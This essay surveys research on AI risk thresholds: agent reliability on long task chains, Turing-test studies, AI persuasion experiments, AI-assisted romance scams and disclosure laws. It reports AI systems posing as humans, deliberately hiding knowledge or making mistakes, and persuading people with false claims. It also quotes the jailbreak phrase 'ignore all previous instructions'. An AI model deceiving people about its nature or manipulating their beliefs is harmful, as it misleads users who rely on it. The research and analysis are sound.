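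An AI system can be too unreliable for ordinary jobs and still be dangerous, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, while an employer wants a system that succeeds every time. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it completed none of them all eight times. An Opus model completed only 17 at least once, but it completed six every time. The Opus model is therefore better suited to bank work, though the Gemini model would come out ahead if one success were enough. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a similar gap in earlier models. The tasks they could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time.

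### The weakest link

Some harms take many steps, and failure at any of them ruins the attempt. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon has to design it, make it and release it, and being brilliant at design doesn't help if they can't make the weapon. Success at harms like this is limited by the weakest ability, so a gap in an AI's abilities may protect against them. This is the best reply to the argument from uneven progress.

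If a plan has 20 steps and a system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it completes the plan only about 36% of the time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a similar model fitted results on research and engineering tasks well. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

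In 2026 Ord changed his mind and decided that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the usual data can't show whether this is true. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. The agent soon fails on tasks with high rates, so the attempts still going are mostly at tasks with low rates. The average failure rate then falls even though the rate for each task stays the same. Telling these explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task.

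*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) provides further evidence that errors don't always multiply. It tested agents on long sequences of requests to software services, where later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the steps when it did them separately. If errors multiplied, it would pass about 35% of 20-step chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, but not every detail. In a real attack, though, nobody would grade the intermediate steps, so the more forgiving standard may be more realistic.

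Whether an attacker can retry each step separately matters even more. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 50% chance of success. A system that must start again after any failure completes the chain in about one in a million attempts. If it can check each step and try it up to ten times, it completes the chain about 98% of the time. If each try also carried a 2% chance of being caught, that would fall to about 45%. A long chain is therefore a strong protection when it contains a step that is slow, expensive, hard to check or likely to attract attention, but a much weaker one when every step is easy to repeat.

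Danger can also arrive suddenly when it depends on AI's weakest step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, finds that the gain from improving one step depends on the others, and comes only once AI is good enough to make longer chains of steps worthwhile. If the same holds for harmful work, years of progress on most of the steps might make little difference until one improvement to the last weak step made the whole chain work. People who had been reassured by that weakness would have little warning.

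This argument supports the claim that serious AI risk requires human-like ability only if the main obstacle to every serious harm is AI's weakness in conversation, reasoning or adaptation. For some harms the obstacle may be adaptation, since long plans run into surprises. For others it may be access to materials, which human-like ability wouldn't provide, or practical skill, which a human accomplice could provide.

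### A phrase or a list

Even people who accept these arguments may want to keep the phrase "human-level AI", because the public understands it more easily than a list of capabilities. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* accepts that AI will be far above people in some respects and well below them in others, but argues that simple terms are still useful where they correspond to crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society. That is a fair point about speeches and headlines, but the phrase can also lead people to the wrong conclusions. *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* warns that it may make them think of consciousness, which a dangerous AI needn't have. The phrase also makes a system that fails at something easy sound harmless.

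"AI that can help an amateur make a biological weapon" is just as easy to understand as the phrase, and it describes the danger directly. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) takes roughly this approach, with limits on harmful uses of AI by people and on harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own.

More seriously, a list may leave out the danger that matters. Sotala expected that some dangerous combinations of abilities were still unknown. Von Wendt proposed seven properties that might make an AI dangerous, including broad capabilities, knowledge of the world, opaqueness and computing power, and said that his list was by no means complete. One of the seven is instability, by which he meant that a system that keeps learning while in use is harder to predict than one that stays as its developers trained it. Learning while in use is close to a human ability, even though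 the list was meant to replace the human benchmark.

Lists of abilities can also give the impression that developers can pick the ones they want and leave out the rest. *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* recommends talking about capabilities because "intelligence" makes people think of mathematics more than politics, and invites arguments about whether a machine really understands. But in the comments, a reader asked why anyone would build an AI highly capable at deception. The reply conceded that talking about capabilities may make people forget that capabilities tend to improve together.

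A sharp rise in a measure of general ability is a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed. A low score is much less informative, because such dangers may not require much general ability.

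## Can AI pass for a person in conversation?

Conversation has an older and better-known test than any other ability in the human-like threshold. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's written questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often if a machine took the man's place. He wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss.

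Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. In 1950, Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about 30 seconds and replies 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer at once would be easy to identify, so playing well took more than being clever, and Turing expected the machine to make mistakes on purpose.

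*Understanding Is a Process* notes that Turing expected a machine to pass by the year 2000. His paper forecast only that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly. A machine could meet that standard by winning 30% of its games. Researchers now usually require 50%, the point at which interrogators do no better than chance.

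### Why a third player makes the test harder

In many versions of the Turing test, the judge chats with only one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, an online game called Human or Not?, which drew more than 1.5 million users and 10 million two-minute chats in its first month. Players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a bot.

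Bots therefore passed as human in about 40% of their chats. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge who answers "human" every time would pass even a bad bot.

In the three-party game, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. A habit of answering "human" no longer helps the machine, since the judge can give that answer only once. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. Jones and Bergen (2026) add in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that doing well in the two-party form shows that people easily mistake a machine for a human, while winning half the games in the three-party form means that judges can't tell the machine from a person. In earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

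### The first pass

Jones and Bergen released their first results as a preprint in March 2025 and published the full study in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that instant answers wouldn't give it away. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

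The four machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of the time; the older GPT-4o; and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. ELIZA was included to check the judges, because if they couldn't tell it from a person, the test would be too insensitive to show anything.

GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

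| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 clearly won more than half its games in both groups. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Among the undergraduates, it won 49 of 108 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the result is not significantly below 50%. But that doesn't prove judges couldn't tell Llama from a person, since the result is also compatible with judges who can spot Llama 60% of the time.

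Far more systems pass by the 30% standard in Turing's forecast. GPT-4.5 and Llama both won over 30% of their games without a persona, at least when the two groups are combined. ELIZA, a 60-year-old program that follows simple rules, fell only seven points short, so 30% looks too low.

### How firm is the 73%?

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of its 254 games, or 72.8%. The usual standard error for a proportion *p* from *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 percentage points here. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 67% to 78%.

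This formula treats every game as independent. But games played by the same judge provide overlapping evidence, because a judge who mistakes one machine for a person will probably do the same with the next. If each judge plays *m* games and the results have a correlation of *r*, the interval becomes √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) times as wide. With four games per judge and a correlation of 0.2, the interval is 26% wider.

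The correction matters for figures that pool all the machines, such as how often judges correctly identified the human. It hardly affects the 73%, because the design had each judge meet GPT-4.5 with the persona only once. The human witnesses also played four rounds each, so an unconvincing person could have lost to GPT-4.5 more than once, but with the same correlation of 0.2, this would widen the interval by only about 7%. The choice of judges seems a bigger source of uncertainty, since the two groups differ by six points and neither was trained in the task.

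Judges who scored GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so GPT-4.5 and the real people must have come across differently. Judges noticed the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. They also point out that real people differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine can seem more human than most of them, just as it might write better poems than most of them.

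That seems right, but it means the result could go out of date. If people come to associate slang and lower-case typing with chatbots, the same performance might no longer pass for human.

### Longer games

Turing suggested five minutes, but that leaves little time to talk, and a typical conversation in the first two groups had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, each fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona.

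GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's win rate is only just significantly above 50% after correcting for multiple comparisons. The time limit changed along with the model, so the drop from 73% to 59% does not show that GPT-5 is a worse impostor.

The comparison is fairer for Llama, which played with the persona against Prolific judges in both experiments. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 games in each experiment, the drop could easily be chance, but it would also fit with extra time helping judges a little. Within the 15-minute experiment, however, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The results from the longer games make it hard to dismiss the original result as due to judges being rushed.

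### What judges asked, and what worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about jobs or plans for the day. In half the games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts reflected the same priorities. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and the flow of the exchange (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some interrogators could say only that an answer felt right.

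Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, like "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either, so these approaches may have worked well, or skilled judges may have been more likely to use them. Asking about the weather and asking about human experiences were among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that a model can easily imitate answers about love or the wind on one's face because people have written so much about them.

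For judges, one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something "that any AI should know". A model with far more general knowledge than the judge must hide it to pass as human, just as the machine in Turing's example must hide its skill at arithmetic.

The test therefore provides little evidence about reasoning, even though judges are free to test it. A pass is evidence about only one of the three abilities in the threshold. Most of these judges would not have noticed if GPT-4.5 had been poor at planning or at learning an unfamiliar game.

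### The ELIZA effect

People readily attribute understanding to simple programs, as users of the original ELIZA did. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect. If judges are that easily fooled, a machine's success may reflect their poor judgment more than its skill. ELIZA's 23% success rate gives this worry some support, especially since GPT-4o without a persona did no better.

In the transcripts, many of the judges who took ELIZA, a bad chatbot from the 1960s, for a person did so because it was unlike the AI they knew. One thought an AI would not be so rude, and another took its replies for sarcasm. This complicates the results, since these judges were relying on their expectations of modern chatbots.

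Careless judges can't explain GPT-4.5's score either. If some judges guessed at random and the rest always recognised ELIZA, ELIZA's 23% would mean that judges guessed in about 46% of games, since it would win half of those. Guessing pulls any machine's score towards 50%, so it would have lowered GPT-4.5's score. To reach 73% overall, GPT-4.5 would have had to win about 93% of the other games. Careless judging is a more serious problem for a machine that scores close to 50%, as Llama did, because guessing can hide attentive judges' ability to tell it from a person.

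### Does the persona count as cheating?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study, so the main experiment shows what GPT-4.5 and Llama can do with a well-chosen prompt. One could argue that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit for passing the test, since the model only followed their directions.

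Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction, and that a model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same manner into a model, and nobody would then credit the prompt. Jones and Bergen also reject the charge that the model won through superficial tricks. They argue that superficial faults can make a model lose, but that tricks alone aren't enough to win because a machine has to seem more human than the actual person beside it in half its games.

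This last argument seems too strong. Many judges decided on style, so a casual tone could persuade them even in a direct comparison. GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old, while the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instruction.

The gap reveals a real limit in the models. The basic prompt included the fact that they were in a Turing test and the goal, but they didn't work out how to behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Deciding what a new situation calls for is part of adaptation, so the basic prompt may be the better test of whether a system is fully human-like. In practice, though, anyone who wants to deceive people can supply the missing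 judgement in a paragraph of instructions.

### Groups, weaker models and machine judges

In Di Maio and colleagues' "Turing Hotel", 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in anonymous groups of four for three minutes. Then everyone, including the AI agents, had to say which of the others in their group were human. The agents ran on small, freely available models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 405 billion for Llama. A prompt gave each agent a personality.

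People scored 72% and the AI judges 47%, mostly because the AI judges mistook too many machines for humans. It isn't clear how good 72% is. The paper describes it as the share of answers that named every human and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time. But it also reports that only half of the participants people picked as human were human. If the 72% instead counts verdicts on individual participants, as one of the paper's charts suggests, then people did about as well as someone who called everyone a machine.

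The study is more useful for its details of what made the machines recognizable. People wrote about five words per message, while the agents wrote more than three times as many, sent more messages, and made about half as many spelling mistakes. None of these clues is related to intelligence, and a developer could easily remove most of them. The study can't show that the leading models would fail in a group, because it used small models and few participants, 13 of them from computing.

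Zhang and colleagues had already compared human and computer judges in a 2022 preprint, *Human or Machine? Turing Tests for Vision and Language*. Most of their tasks, such as captioning pictures and naming associated words, were narrower than an open interrogation. They found that simple computer judges told human answers from machine answers better than people did. The AI judges in the Turing Hotel did worse than people, but they were ordinary chat models with no training for the task. Suitable software may therefore be able to detect a machine that people cannot tell from a person.

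### What would a pass prove?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any Turing test of fixed length without thinking. Its programmers write in advance a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish it.

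Nobody could build this machine for a test of reasonable length. Suppose a judge has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. In a conversation of eight messages, about four come from the judge, so the table would need entries for 1,000^4, or a trillion, sequences. The 15-minute conversations typically had 22 messages, about 11 of them from the judge, which would require 10^33 entries. Llama's 405 billion parameters can't store anywhere near that many, so it must somehow construct suitable replies to messages it has never seen.

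Block could accept all this, because his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. The argument is a good reason not to infer a mind from a transcript. It matters less for judging risk, which depends on what a system can do. If a lookup table's replies persuaded a clerk to reveal a password, the damage would be the same as if a thinking fraudster had done it.

Other critics complain that Turing didn't specify who the judges should be or what they should know about the witnesses. In *The Turing Test Is a Thought Experiment* (2023), the philosopher Bernardo Gonçalves argues that Turing never meant to design a laboratory protocol. On this reading, Turing used the game to make people reconsider what they meant by thinking, and he varied its details to answer particular opponents, so the missing details aren't a defect.

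This is a good defence of Turing, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the test as an alarm, because a thought experiment has no pass mark. Someone who says that AI becomes dangerous when it passes the Turing test still has to choose the judges, the time limit and the score, and different choices move the date of the first pass by years. On Jones and Bergen's version of the test, AI had met the conversational part of the threshold by March 2025. Anyone who still thinks human-like ability is far off now has to base that view on reasoning, adaptation or a stricter test of conversation.

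### Stricter tests

The Effective Altruism Forum post *large language models pass the turing test*, which discusses the preprint, argues that nobody should say AI has passed the test until it does so under further conditions. The best-known set of such conditions comes from a $20,000 bet made in 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029.

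Their rules require three judges and four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

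A judge with two hours instead of five minutes could invent a card game, teach it to the candidate and play it an hour later, or return to an early answer to see whether the candidate contradicts it. A system would need some reasoning and adaptation to pass such a test, so a pass would be evidence about much more of the threshold than Jones and Bergen's result is.

But three judges are very few. A computer with a 30% chance of convincing each judge independently would convince at least two of them about 22% of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but a single pass under these rules would still be weaker statistical evidence than 254 short games.

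Using expert judges would also improve the tests. In experiments so far, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them. That is little guide to how a specialist would do, especially one who had practised and been told after each verdict whether it was right. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, expert judges, practice and payment for accuracy as future work. No machine is known to have passed a test under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, or any other test that combines expert judges with sessions of several hours. This shouldn't be counted as a failure, because there is no sign that anyone has run such a test with a current model.

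## Does human-like conversation itself cause serious harm?

A machine that talks like a person could harm people by deceiving them about what it is, by changing their opinions, or by becoming so important to them that they neglect everyone else. Only the first requires people to believe falsely that the machine is human. If a machine can persuade people or win their affection while they know it is a machine, the resulting harm doesn't depend on its ability to pass a Turing test.

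### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against machines that pass as human. He compared them to counterfeit money, which cheats whoever accepts it and, if there is enough of it, makes people distrust real money too. He feared that fake people would destroy the trust that a free society depends on, and he wanted severe penalties for anyone who made them or passed them on.

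In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could do the befriending. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, believing that both were people. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, which made small typing errors, took a few minutes to reply and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human persuaded 18%.

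Those percentages represent only ten and four volunteers who said yes. A paired test gives a p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two partners were equally convincing) between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers said yes to both. The partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners were university recruits with far less practice than real scammers. The evidence that the volunteers trusted the AI more is somewhat firmer (p = 0.007). The study makes it plausible that an AI can maintain a false identity for a week and get someone to do what it asks, but it doesn't show that AI is better at this than professional criminals.

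Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these scams, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than AI, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money.

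In these scams, the victim correctly believes they are dealing with a person. AI lets that person communicate in fluent Spanish or Arabic and handle more victims at once. A test of whether AI can pass as human therefore misses much of what AI already contributes to fraud.

The financial losses are large but hard to attribute to conversation. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, but made up only about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. Victims can't report AI they didn't notice. But the figures also cover cloned voices, forged documents and fake videos,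 so they don't measure the harm from conversation alone. The FBI puts losses to romance and confidence scams at $929 million, but doesn't separate those that involved AI.

Phishing figures need similar care. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report that AI-enabled campaigns got up to 54% of people to click, compared with roughly 12% for traditional ones. "Up to" suggests that the report compares the best AI campaigns with typical traditional ones. Phishing emails also often involve no conversation.

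### Changing minds

The best evidence that AI can out-argue people comes from a series of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with four groups of people. About 4,000 participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group's effect with the effect of a chat about a non-political subject.

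| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still finished 4.1 points behind.

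In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, though giving away a few pence of a bonus is much easier than giving away savings.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations.

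The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on its speed and the length of its messages, not on seeming human. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared, even though participants rated it 7.5 points higher for human-likeness than the unrestricted version.

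Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were bad at noticing false claims. This evidence is partly correlational, because slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of the conversation. But the information explanation fits the result of the slowed-down test better than any explanation based on charm.

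An earlier study had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use "deep canvassing", a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences, made it less persuasive.

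In the 2025 study, giving models information about the participant, such as their existing views and demographic details, added only 0.43 points on average, although many people fear that AI will manipulate them by learning about them personally. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attributed to how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage.

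The researchers also built a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies. It raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the most advanced system. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A system that can answer objections has an advantage over a fixed message, whether or not it sounds like a person.

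These results probably overstate what AI could do in an ordinary political campaign, where nobody pays people to listen. Opinions of candidates may also be harder to change. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an American experiment with more than 2,300 people before the 2024 election. After about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Donald Trump, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale.

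### Does it matter whether people know?

In the 2026 experiments, the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Other researchers have varied what they tell people, which tests more directly whether the harm depends on a false belief.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It changed opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was AI. The notice could hardly have made a difference, because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's minds when they know it is an AI, but it can't show whether the chatbot would be more persuasive if they believed it was human.

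In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was an expert, and they gave it either a neutral or a human-like tone. Neither change significantly affected how much the chatbot reduced people's beliefs. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

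Labels on written messages have had similarly little effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a study of policy messages, about nine in ten people believed the label they saw, whether it named an AI or a human author. Messages labeled as human-written were about one point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. Some older experiments did find that AI labels reduced persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

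The most important exception is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would find a machine less threatening.

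The study excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. This may have exaggerated the difference. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap would shrink from about 6 points to 4. The gap would disappear only if the 87 had become more convinced of the conspiracy theory, which seems unlikely. Posing as human therefore probably helps an AI persuade people on some sensitive subjects, but an AI can also persuade people without it.

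Telling people what an AI is trying to do may protect them more than telling them it is an AI. In a third group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect fell by about half, to 6.3 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise found that models persuade people less when those people think the models are politically biased.

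Disclosing an interest in people's choices doesn't always help them, however. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary investment funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. People may need to see exactly how a system is meant to influence them, as they did in the political experiment, before they become more careful.

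### Attachment without deception

People can also become close to something they know is a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from either real students or a language model and were not tailored to the participant.

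Students who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to real people, with average scores of 4.48 and 3.85 on a nine-step scale. The AI's answers contained more about feelings and relationships. Students who were told their partner was an AI felt less close, but they still ended about one step closer than they started. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people confided more in a chatbot with a human introduction, even though most of them suspected it was a bot.

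People can feel close to someone after a 15-minute exchange without depending on them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly varied whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The randomised comparisons were less alarming. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but they tended to reduce dependence.

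That experiment compared different ways of using a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested this by assigning people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives, but people who saw more human qualities in it reported more effect on their relationships. People can see human qualities in a chatbot without mistaking it for a human.

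Averages can also hide rare but severe harms. A trial of a few hundred people over three weeks would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000 after a year, even though that harm would affect hundreds of people among millions of users. These trials are decent evidence against rapid, widespread harm, but they provide little evidence about the most vulnerable users.

### Should developers track persuasion?

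AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is a danger they should test for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The revised policy focuses on harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

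By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It was concerned that people could misuse models to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. It said the addition put its research on how AI manipulates people into practice.

The evidence partly supports each company. AI's effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, which suggests that one conversation rarely does anything irreversible and favours OpenAI's position. But persuasion is measurable, and investigators looking for misuse after release may struggle to spot it in private conversations that seem harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Testing persuasion before release seems worthwhile even if no current model is close to causing a catastrophe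 this way, because otherwise nobody would know when that changed.

### Rules for machines that seem human

Lawmakers have mostly started with disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule directly addresses Dennett's worry, at least where companies obey it. Criminals won't obey it, and breaking it takes little skill. In the romance-baiting experiment, one added instruction was enough to make the models hide that they were AI.

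Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI will probably do little to reduce its persuasiveness, because labels have had little effect. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* recommends further safeguards, such as teaching people to assess what they read. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors. A chatbot's operator would then have to disclose the chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI. They point out that operators could lie about the purpose, so someone would need to check.

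California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When operators know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break.

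China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene. This approach fits the evidence on attachment better than labeling the chatbot as AI, because people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. It also requires companies to monitor their users' feelings, which creates a privacy problem.

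### From personal harm to serious risk

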